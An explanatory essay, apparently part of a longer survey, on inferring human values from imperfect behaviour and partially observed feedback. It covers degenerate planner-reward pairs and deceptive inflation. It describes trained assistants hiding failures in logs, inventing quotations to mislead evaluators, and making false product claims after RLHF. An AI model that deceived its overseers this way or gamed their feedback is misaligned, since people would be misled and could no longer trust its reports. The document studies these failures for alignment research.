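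For example, an owner sets an alarm every evening early enough for a run, then switches it off every morning and goes back to sleep. Most people would say that the owner wants to run but gives in to comfort. In numbers, that could mean the run is worth 3 and the extra sleep 1, but the owner counts anything immediate four times over. In the evening both are still in the future, so the run wins by 3 to 1 and the owner sets the alarm. In the morning the sleep is immediate and counts as 4, which is more than the run's 3.

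| Explanation | What the owner values | How the owner chooses | What a robot serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Run 3, extra sleep 1 | Highest total, counting anything immediate four times | Help the owner get up |
| Indifferent planner | Nothing | Follows this routine whatever the values are | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner | 1 for setting the alarm at night and 1 for switching it off in the morning | Highest immediate reward | Keep the routine as it is |
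| Anti-greedy planner | −1 for each of those two actions | Lowest immediate reward | Prevent both actions |
| Reversed | Run −3, extra sleep −1 | Lowest total, counting anything immediate four times | Keep the owner in bed |

All five explanations predict the same behaviour. In the last row, −3 is lower than −1, so the owner sets the alarm in the evening, and −4 is lower than −3, so the owner sleeps on in the morning.

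Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three rows degenerate pairs, which exist for any policy, and write them as $(p_\pi,0)$, $(p_g,R_\pi)$ and $(-p_g,-R_\pi)$. The planner $p_\pi$ ignores its input, $p_g$ takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and $R_\pi$ gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. A negated planner treats every reward function as its opposite, so the two minus signs cancel and $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$. The greedy row describes Christiano's imitator, since a robot that maximises $R_\pi$ can only repeat what the owner does.

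### Why simplicity doesn't choose between them

These explanations look contrived, but the paper's main result is that Occam's razor, the usual preference for the simplest theory that fits, does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A learner can then give explanations with shorter programs a higher initial probability, for instance by halving the probability for every extra bit.

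Take any compatible pair $(p,R)$, including the true one. One short instruction, "apply $p$ to $R$", turns it into the policy $\pi$. Another short instruction turns the policy into the indifferent pair: "return $\pi$ whatever the input, and set all rewards to zero". If the instructions together take at most $c$ bits, then

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c.$$

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest, so the indifferent pair and the other two degenerate pairs are each within $c$ bits of the minimum. The result looks weaker than it is in the alarm clock example, because a two-step routine hardly needs a program. A person's whole policy would need an enormous program, and the length of a few extra instructions would be negligible in comparison.

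The reversed pair $(-p,-R)$ has nearly the same complexity as $(p,R)$, because adding two minus signs turns either pair into the other. So simplicity gives a learner almost no reason to think that the owner likes running rather than hates it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the simplest one. The true pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to get such details right. The degenerate pairs contain no such details, because in them the owner either never makes a mistake or makes one at every step. What counts as a mistake also differs between cultures, between people, and even within one person when the questions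 come in a different order. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

### Where the argument is open to attack

A reversed pair within $c$ bits of the true one can still start out much less probable. If it needs ten more bits, a learner that halves a pair's prior probability for each extra bit initially considers the true pair about a thousand times more likely. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer made a related complaint about an earlier draft, noting that the constant could be large and that the number of pairs that count as "simplest" grows exponentially with it.

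This helps the learner less than it seems to, because the ten bits depend on the programming language. The ordinary explanation of the alarm is shorter in a language where "maximise" is a basic command and "minimise" takes extra work, but the reversed explanation is shorter if "minimise" is the basic command. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could even design a language in which the true pair is the single symbol "0". Their theorem covers only languages in which the conversions take little code, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. If a designer gets the right answer by choosing the language, the answer came from the designer and the learner did not discover it.

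A more interesting objection is that the same argument would count against using simplicity to find the laws of nature, and most people think simplicity is a good guide there. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws. The same history also fits an empty void with a law that exactly these events then happen, or initial conditions that list every event with laws that do nothing. Adding a few symbols to a description of the history produces either of these explanations, just as adding a few symbols to a policy produces a degenerate pair.

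The objection exposes a real gap. The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are almost as short as the shortest pair, but it doesn't identify the shortest pair. Perhaps the most compact way to generate a person's behaviour is to write down their true values and planner and run them. The indifferent pair needs some program for the policy, so it would then have to contain the true pair and would be slightly longer. The reasons for the conjecture don't exclude this. The true pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the conjecture depends on whether the behaviour has a shorter description that doesn't use the true pair.

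Defenders of the argument have two replies. The first, that physicists don't need to choose because every decomposition predicts the same events, is only partly convincing. Physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and a void with a list of events gives no sensible answer. The second reply seems better. There is good reason to think that the universe runs on laws that stay the same when the starting conditions change, but little reason to think that a brain contains a reward function and a separate procedure for maximising it. The shortest program for a person would probably have many parts, such as habits, reflexes, moods and plans. Somebody would still have to decide which of them a robot should serve and which it should correct, so the learner may be unable to tell the teacher's values from the teacher's errors even if the conjecture is false.

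Measuring complexity differently doesn't obviously help. The appendix to the paper adds running time to program length, to penalise slow explanations. The indifferent pair still scores well, because running it takes about as long as running the policy. Penalising only complicated values also fails, because no reward function is simpler than zero. Penalising only complicated planners doesn't rule out the greedy planner.

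### Looking inside the person

So far, behaviour has been the only evidence, but a learner might also see how a person arrives at a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. The cards make that unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational under both.

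If Alice were a program, reading her code could settle the matter. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if the variable named after the cards actually represents the cards, and the parts of a brain have no names. This is Wentworth's pointing problem applied to the teacher's brain instead of the learner's model.

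In a later talk, Armstrong illustrated the point with a diagram of an agent, with boxes for knowledge and preferences that combine to produce actions. He erased the labels and showed that the diagram works equally well with the two boxes swapped. The researcher Daniel Filan asked whether "preference" means more than that, because preferring something ought to make a person more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion is necessary. He thought that each added piece of structure rules out a huge number of interpretations, but that the pieces he had tried were still not nearly enough.

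### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People distinguish each other's values from their errors every day. Someone tells a friend, "You don't really want that third drink," and other people mostly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann are fairly hopeful that a small set of them might let a learner infer the rest from data.

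Such assumptions often enter a system unnoticed. In Armstrong's example, a programmer builds a filter for clickbait, sees it remove an article that obviously isn't clickbait, and fixes the "bug". In doing so, the programmer adds a value judgment. This tends to work because people's values are similar. Steinhardt and Evans describe a harder case, in which somebody attacks a pilot in the cockpit and the pilot hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values is contentious, but software that sorts video into "actions" will build in one view or the other before any learning starts.

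The split between values and errors also determines what a learner may do to people. If an advert leads someone to buy a product, it may have informed a rational customer or pushed the customer into a purchase they don't value. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides a person's values when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour serves those values poorly. By that definition, leaving an irrational person alone can also count as overriding their values. For example, a robot that was sure of the ordinary explanation of the alarm clock would have a reason to force its owner out of bed.

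One possible shared assumption is resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of their limited time and brainpower. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that it may avoid the problem that makes simplicity fail. A learner that made this assumption would expect particular kinds of error and give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. It would rule out the anti-greedy owner, who works hard to get the worst of everything. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. Many biases look efficient only for the environments where humans evolved, and treating them as efficient assumes that people's goals are roughly evolution's goals.

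In Armstrong's later programme, as *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* summarises it, the learner starts by collecting simple preferences of the form "A is better than B", each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. It then sorts them by level, with preferences about preferences first, and combines them into one utility function. The rules for sorting and combining are also normative assumptions, but at least they are written down, so people can argue about them.

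### An attempt to learn biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how few assumptions a learner needs. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the wrong biases might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

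They used a neural network as the planner. It takes in a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Because the network is differentiable, the same training method that adjusts the planner to fit known rewards can also run the other way, and adjust the rewards until the planner reproduces the observed behaviour. All versions assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. That isn't enough, since a demonstrator with reversed values and a reversed planner can be perfectly consistent too. So they tried two further assumptions:

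- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal behaviour, and training then adjusts planner and rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.
- The learner knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. The network learns the planner from those, and the researchers then freeze it and use it to infer the rewards in the remaining tasks.

The demonstrators were simulated, so the researchers knew their true rewards. They moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. There were six types of demonstrator. One was optimal, and two discounted hyperbolically, one foreseeing its own temptations and the other not. Another was short-sighted, and the last two overestimated and underestimated how reliably their moves would succeed. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve demonstrators in all. The learner saw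 8,000 demonstrations, with known rewards for 7,000 of them under the second assumption. The score was the share of the possible true reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards. The researchers also rearranged the walls and checked how often the learner correctly predicted the demonstrator's moves.

| Teacher model | Reward, average of all demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
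|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with no further assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Learned, starting close to optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Assumed optimal, using the network | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumed noisily rational, using the network | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Assumed near-optimal, computed exactly | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

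The first row fits the theorem. Without a further assumption, the learner predicted the demonstrator better than any other version but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. With the optimal demonstrator, the version in the last row predicted worst and recovered the rewards best, although three others in the table beat it on average across all demonstrators. Prediction scores are hard to interpret here because several moves are often equally good. The paper also reports the same 2.6 per cent for all twelve demonstrators, which looks odd, but a variant that trained planner and rewards in turns did no better, at −3.9 per cent. The results are direct evidence that a learner can predict behaviour well without recovering the values behind it.

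With either assumption, learning the biases beat assuming the wrong ones on average. Shah and colleagues still call their findings mixed, because they judged that the network's inaccurate planning lowered performance more than learning the biases raised it. The exact planner's advantage is fragile, though. It did very well with most of the biased demonstrators, but its score fell from 98.1 to 8.7 per cent when the optimal demonstrator became noisy.

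Shah later said on Filan's podcast, AXRP, that he had expected known rewards to help much more than the assumption of near-optimality, and was surprised that they helped only a little more. He also said that he couldn't define formally what it means to plan "in the same way" in different environments. In practice the experiment still relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions, along with other assumptions. He was not at all convinced that the method would matter for aligning very capable systems.

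The same conversation includes an example of a disputed normative assumption. Shah suggested that a system that sees someone eat cake should allow for a short-term bias rather than conclude that the person doesn't care about living long. Filan objected that someone can care about living long and also like cake. They could agree on every fact about what the person eats and still disagree about whether eating the cake was a mistake.

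### Getting the assumptions from labels and language models

Later work has made the known-rewards approach much more effective. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) drop the planner. They train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. Because the network doesn't have to represent how people plan, the behaviour can be arbitrarily irrational, or consist of gestures that don't pursue the goal at all. They prove that the method approaches the best possible inference with enough data, and it came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark.

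The proof requires new behaviour to come from the same source as the training examples, which is reasonable within a laboratory task. Filan mentioned that economists can create known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are exactly twice as good as one for anybody who wants the prize. But the proof does not cover a learner that is trained on lottery choices and then applied to choices about careers or friendships, where people may make different kinds of mistakes and nobody can write down the true rewards. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) hints at how such transfer can fail, though it studied language models rather than people. It fitted preferences and decision errors to the models' answers to direct questions, and the fit mispredicted what the same models did in economic games. In every game the models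 earned more for themselves than the fit implied.

Another source of assumptions is what people have written about each other. In his talk, Armstrong hoped to "unlock" the research in psychology, which is full of statements about what is and isn't a bias. A learner needs enough assumptions to understand these statements before it can use them, and he guessed that the first 2 per cent of the work might be the hardest. Language models can now read that literature. The theorem still applies because writing is behaviour too, and "I should have got up" is evidence of a mistake only if people are usually sincere and right when they say such things. But that assumption is much easier to state than a full list of human errors.

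Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, put a language model to this use. It reads each comparison in a set of human feedback and estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The reward model then treats the person as more or less reliable for that one comparison, by setting

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(\theta-D))},$$

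where $\theta$ is the point at which suspicion starts to count and $k$ is how sharply it does. With $k=10$ and $\theta=0.5$, a choice that looks 90 per cent likely to be biased gets a $\beta$ of about 0.02, and one that looks 10 per cent likely gets 0.98. Even if three people out of four give the biased answer, the fourth then has about 18 times as much influence at the start of training as the other three together.

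In their experiments, three quarters of the training labels favoured the biased answer, but the adjusted models still chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way. The labels were simulated, and the questions had correct answers. One was the Linda puzzle, where many people rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", although it cannot be. Probability theory shows that this rating is an error, but it cannot show whether a preference for cake is one. A judge that misclassified that preference as a bias would filter it out of the reward.

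The method also needed assumptions that the language model didn't supply. For some kinds of bias, the model's verdicts were systematically backwards, so Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each kind to find these cases and reverse the verdicts. Without the annotations, the method would have treated people as most reliable when they were making those mistakes.

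## What can be learned from a teacher who does not see everything?

The Linda puzzle shows people making a reasoning error, but a teacher who reasons perfectly can still give misleading feedback if something important happens out of sight, as when the cleaning robot fills the cupboard. A learner has a better chance of correcting for this second kind of mistake, because it often knows exactly what the teacher saw. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues drop the assumption that the teacher sees everything and work out how much it helps the learner to know what the teacher saw.

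### Learning how good things look

Let $\tau$ be a course of events and $O(\tau)$ what the teacher sees of it, such as a photograph or a log file. After seeing $o$, the teacher gives a probability $B(\tau\mid o)$ to each course of events that might lie behind it. These probabilities are the belief model. The teacher then makes a noisily rational choice between expected returns:

$$P(o\succ o')=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar G(o)-\bar G(o')]\big),\qquad \bar G(o)=\sum_{\tau}B(\tau\mid o)\,G(\tau).$$

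Ordinary preference learning leaves $B$ out and treats every comparison as if the teacher had seen everything. If chance plays no part in what the teacher sees, unlimited comparisons then lead the learner to

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\bar G(O(\tau)),$$

up to a constant. This is how good the events look to the teacher. If the cleaning robot's owner is 80 per cent sure that a tidy photograph means a clean room, then cleaning and hiding both score $0.8\times10+0.2\times2=8.4$. RL goes on to maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ under a policy, when it should maximise $J$, the average of the true return.

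The two averages agree if the teacher is a perfect Bayesian reasoner who knows the robot's policy. An owner who knows that the robot hides the mess on half of all days would value each tidy photograph at 6, which is right on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The agreement also wouldn't last through training, because the robot could start hiding the mess every day while the learned score for a tidy photograph stayed at 6.

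### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The teacher can be wrong in either direction. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each course of events:

$$E^+(\tau)=\max(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)-G(\tau)),\qquad E^-(\tau)=\max(0,\,G(\tau)-G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)).$$

"When Your AIs Deceive You" compares a policy's average errors with those of a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best. *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, so it looks better partly because it misleads the teacher more. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. *Overjustification* means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower $J$, so the teacher gets a more accurate picture of worse work. The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student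 who has one hour a week to talk to an advisor. The student could report on last week's work in fifteen minutes, but spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main negative result assumes that chance plays no part in what the teacher sees. Suppose that some policy $\pi^*$ is truly optimal but doesn't maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$, and that training produces a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that does maximise it but isn't truly optimal. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

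The reason is that, for any policy, the gap $J_{\text{obs}}-J$ equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), which studies the same problem in AI agents, calls this gap the evaluation error. Moving from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the gap must widen. Either overestimation rises, which together with the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, or underestimation falls, which together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

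### A log file with nothing in it

Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software while the user reads only the log. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, then either stops or tries to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run on the card. If it tries, it can also add a command that discards error messages, so that a failed attempt leaves no trace. The drivers are worth 1 to the user, and a working CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more.

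Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log ends after the drivers, the user thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5. The user therefore estimates the return at −2. When the log shows a failure, the user correctly estimates the return at −4. Hiding a failure thus raises the user's estimate by 2 points but lowers the actual return by 1 point.

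The left half of the table gives the averages for this case. In the right half, the installation works only one time in ten, and when the log doesn't show the outcome, the user is 90 per cent sure that the installation failed.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True return (works 50%) | How it looks (suspicion 50%) | True return (works 10%) | How it looks (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
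| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

On the left, the assistant should log its errors but learns to hide them, a behavior called deceptive inflation. It would learn to log them only if the user were more than five sixths sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

More suspicion doesn't help on the right, where success is so unlikely that the assistant should stop. Stopping looks very bad to this user, so the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification. No level of suspicion leads to the correct policy here, because an attempt with hidden errors always looks better than stopping. It leaves the same log as stopping if it fails, and a visible success if it works.

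In another example, the assistant installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The log shows a failure but not a success, unless the assistant asks for a long log that the user would rather not read. A success is worth 5 points, or 4 with the long log, and a failure is worth −1. If success and failure are equally likely, the best policy is to try without the long log. But a user who is 90 per cent sure that silence means success values a silent log at 4.5 points. The assistant can produce that log without trying to install NumPy, so it doesn't try. If the user is only 10 per cent sure, the assistant tries and asks for the long log.

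Lang and colleagues also trained policies on simulated comparisons, for a range of penalties and levels of suspicion. In the CUDA example, the learned behaviour changed exactly where the calculation predicted, and in the NumPy example, it did so with four exceptions.

### Do trained language models mislead their evaluators?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in language models, with real people as judges. One model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. The answers were judged by 35 people hired online, who had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs; they had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The researchers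 paid evaluators more for correct verdicts and didn't tell them whether an output came from before or after RLHF. They sampled 250 questions for each task.

For the reading task, they trained against two different reward models, one built from human judgments of similar arguments and one from general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which a pilot study had shown is roughly how people judge programs.

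| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were correct. Afterwards, the reading model invented quotations and statistics that people found convincing, and it argued consistently for wrong answers, where the earlier model had sometimes contradicted itself halfway through. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones passed the evaluators' own tests more often. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so their mistakes didn't come from a lack of effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead,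 the model gave more right answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in the code. The training program had cut the stories so short that, by a language model's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could no longer be answered from what was left. The reward models never received the stories. So the model being trained mostly couldn't find the right answer, and would not have been rewarded for finding it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, their model gave the same letter for about 98 per cent of its answers.

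They then repeated the general-reward experiment with a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original it had stayed near chance. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy remained close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which must also have depended on the older model or other details. They corrected only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human study. In programming, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems, they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect.

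*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because busy people can't check a long text either. That is a reasonable thing to study, but their paper hadn't mentioned this choice and had presented the training as standard practice. The experiment is still good evidence for the narrower claim that training against a grader that can't check whether an answer is true can produce arguments that fool people who can check, at least when they have three minutes. It is poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF does this.

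A year later, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner measurement in *Machine Bullshit*. They simulated a shop in which the customer sees only prices and relies on an assistant for all other information. They varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it lacked the feature, or showed neither. They then compared a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction.

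| What the assistant knows about the feature | Claims the product has it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model the question in multiple-choice form, to estimate what it internally took to be true. They concluded that RLHF hadn't confused the model about the facts, but that it had mostly stopped reporting them. Another language model sorted the claims, which is a minor weakness for such simple statements. The larger limitation is that satisfaction before delivery is an especially bad target, and a company that waited until customers had used the product would get different feedback. But the result is very close to deceptive inflation as Lang and colleagues define it, because the customer doesn't see the product and the assistant learns to make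 it look better than it is.

### If the learner knows what the teacher believes

A learner in the shop could read the same ratings differently. If a customer is pleased to hear that a phone supports 5G, the customer evidently wants 5G, and the learner should find a phone that has it. To do this, the learner must track what the customer believed when giving the rating. Lang and colleagues ask how much a learner can infer this way if it knows the belief model exactly and has unlimited comparisons.

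They treat $B$ as a matrix with a row for each thing the teacher might see and a column for each course of events. Comparisons reveal the product $BG$, the expected return behind each observation, up to a constant. A return function $\tilde G$ therefore fits the feedback exactly when

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma.$$

The kernel, $\ker B$, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under all of the teacher's beliefs. Such a change would not affect the teacher's choices. The matrix $\Gamma$ turns rewards for single states into returns for whole sequences of states, so its image, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, contains the returns that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of $\ker B$ and $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ the *ambiguity*. It is more serious than the uncertainty about returns that remains when the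 teacher sees everything, which never changes the best policy. When the teacher sees only part of what happens, two return functions that fit the teacher's choices equally well can make opposite behaviours optimal.

The cleaning robot can show both possibilities. Let $x$ be the worth of cleaning and $y$ the worth of hiding, with a visible mess at 0. Suppose the bin is sometimes near and sometimes far, and the owner knows which. With the bin near, the owner is 75 per cent sure that a tidy photograph means cleaning, and with the bin far, only 25 per cent sure. The owner from the earlier example, who values cleaning at 10 and hiding at 2, will treat the two photographs as worth 8 and 4:

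$$\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}8\\4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The only solution is $x=10$, $y=2$, which resolves the ambiguity even though the owner has never looked inside the cupboard. The owner's beliefs don't have to be accurate, as long as the robot knows what they are. The result depends on the restriction to $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, which here means that a hidden mess is equally bad wherever the bin stands. If the owner might mind more on some days than on others, the robot would have four unknowns but only two equations.

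Now suppose the owner thinks cleaning and hiding equally likely whatever the distance:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6\\6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The true values fit, but so does any other pair of numbers that adds up to 12, such as 6 and 6 or 2 and 10. A robot that settles on 2 and 10 will hide the mess on purpose, and more photographs will not correct its error.

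The software examples include both cases. In the NumPy example, the ambiguity vanishes. The learner can work out the value of stopping after Python from runs whose logs show clearly what happened, then use the feedback on the silent log to work out how much a quiet success adds. In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. A learner that understands the user's beliefs perfectly may still assign an enormous value to success with errors discarded, which gives it a reason to discard them.

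### How well it works, and with a slightly wrong belief model

Lang and colleagues tried this on simulated users in the two software examples, with the exact choice probabilities and the true belief matrix supplied. Each example appears twice, and each result was the same in all ten training runs.

| Example | Chance of success | User's belief about a silent log | Ordinary learning | Learning with the belief model | Best policy |
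|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stops | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Long log | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Ordinary learning failed all four times, and learning with the belief model succeeded three times. It failed in the CUDA example, where ambiguity remains. Ambiguity also remains in the second row, where Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. Another of their examples shows that a return function can fit the feedback under the correct belief model and still lead to worse behaviour than maximising how good things look. So a correct belief model isn't automatically safe to use. Where ambiguity remains, the learner also needs a cautious way to choose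 among the return functions that fit.

Nobody will know a real person's belief matrix exactly. For the case without ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors do limited harm. If the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most $\rho$, and $\rho$ is small enough, then

$$\lVert\tilde G-G\rVert\le\rho\,\lVert G\rVert\,Q,$$

where $Q$ depends on the belief matrix and the environment but not on $\rho$. Halving the error in the beliefs halves the limit on the error in the returns.

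How reassuring this is depends on $Q$, which can be huge when the matrix is close to an ambiguous one. In the example with the bin, suppose the robot puts the owner's confidence at 71 and 29 per cent when it is really 75 and 25. It infers about 10.8 for cleaning and 1.2 for hiding, which is close enough. But suppose the owner's confidence barely varies with the distance, at 55 and 45 per cent. If the robot makes an error of the same size and assumes 51 and 49, it infers 26 for cleaning and −14 for hiding. If it assumes 49 and 51, it infers −14 for cleaning and 26 for hiding, and fills the cupboard. The robot learns about hiding only from the differences between the owner's beliefs on different days, so when those differences are small, it has to know them very precisely.

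Designers can also try to reduce what the teacher misses. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgments that are easy to collect because the person sees only part of what happened with a few that are harder to collect because the person sees everything. They would also like people to be able to ask the AI system what happened, though a system trained to answer such questions may learn to give whatever answer the person would believe.

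### Beliefs about features

There is a more basic problem with the belief matrix. Somebody who reads a log doesn't assign probabilities to every possible history of the computer. They form a rough idea of a few things that matter, such as whether the package works. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe a belief as a list of feature strengths. Let $\lambda_i(\tau)$ be how strongly feature $i$ is really present in a course of events, and $\varepsilon_i(\tau)$ how strongly the teacher believes it is. With a weight $\theta_i$ for how much the teacher cares about each feature,

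$$G(\tau)=\sum_i\theta_i\,\lambda_i(\tau),\qquad G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_i\theta_i\,\varepsilon_i(\tau).$$

The weights are the same in both sums. The teacher has the right values but applies them to a mistaken view of what happened, so a learner that infers the weights from the feedback can apply them to what really happened.

A belief model is *complete* if feedback leaves no ambiguity about the returns. Ignoring the additive constant, this happens when every true list of features is a weighted sum of believed lists. In the bin example, the believed lists for "cleaned" and "hidden" are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The true list for cleaning, (1, 0), is 1.5 times the first minus 0.5 times the second, so cleaning must be worth $1.5\times8-0.5\times4=10$. If the owner always believes (0.5, 0.5), no weighted sum of believed lists gives (1, 0).

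The learner would still need to know which features the teacher thinks in. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with *covering*. An assumed model covers the true one if, for any values the teacher might have, some weights in the assumed model reproduce both the feedback and the true returns. The learner's features can then differ from the teacher's. For example, the owner might think only about how properly the room has been tidied, while the robot uses two features, "off the floor" and "in the bin". With weights of 2 and 8, cleaning comes to 10 and hiding to 2. If the owner's beliefs about the bin are as before, the tidy photographs come to 8 and 4, as they should.

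If the assumed model covers the true one and is complete, any weights that fit the feedback give the right returns. Covering means some set of weights gets both the feedback and the returns right, and completeness means every other set that predicts the same feedback gives the same returns.

Meeting one of these requirements makes the other harder to meet. Adding features makes it easier to cover whatever the teacher has in mind, but it also gives the learner more weights to determine. Suppose the robot adds a feature for the colour of the bin bag, which the owner never thinks about. Feedback can't settle the weight of that feature, so the model is no longer complete, and the robot may give bag colour a large weight.

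Lang and Forré suggest getting the features from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that developers then adapt to particular tasks. Such a network already represents many features in its internal activity, which might cover most of what an evaluator could have in mind. Developers would adapt the model to mimic the evaluator's beliefs and use its internal activity as the believed features $\varepsilon_i$. The learner would use these features to fit weights to the feedback, then apply the weights to a representation of the actual events.

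The adapted network would have to reproduce the evaluator's misunderstandings, which requires data on what evaluators believe as well as what they prefer. Its features would also have to mean the same thing whether applied to the situation as the evaluator believes it to be or as it is, or a weight learned on one would be meaningless on the other. With thousands of features, completeness is also doubtful, unless something biases the learner toward simple sets of weights.

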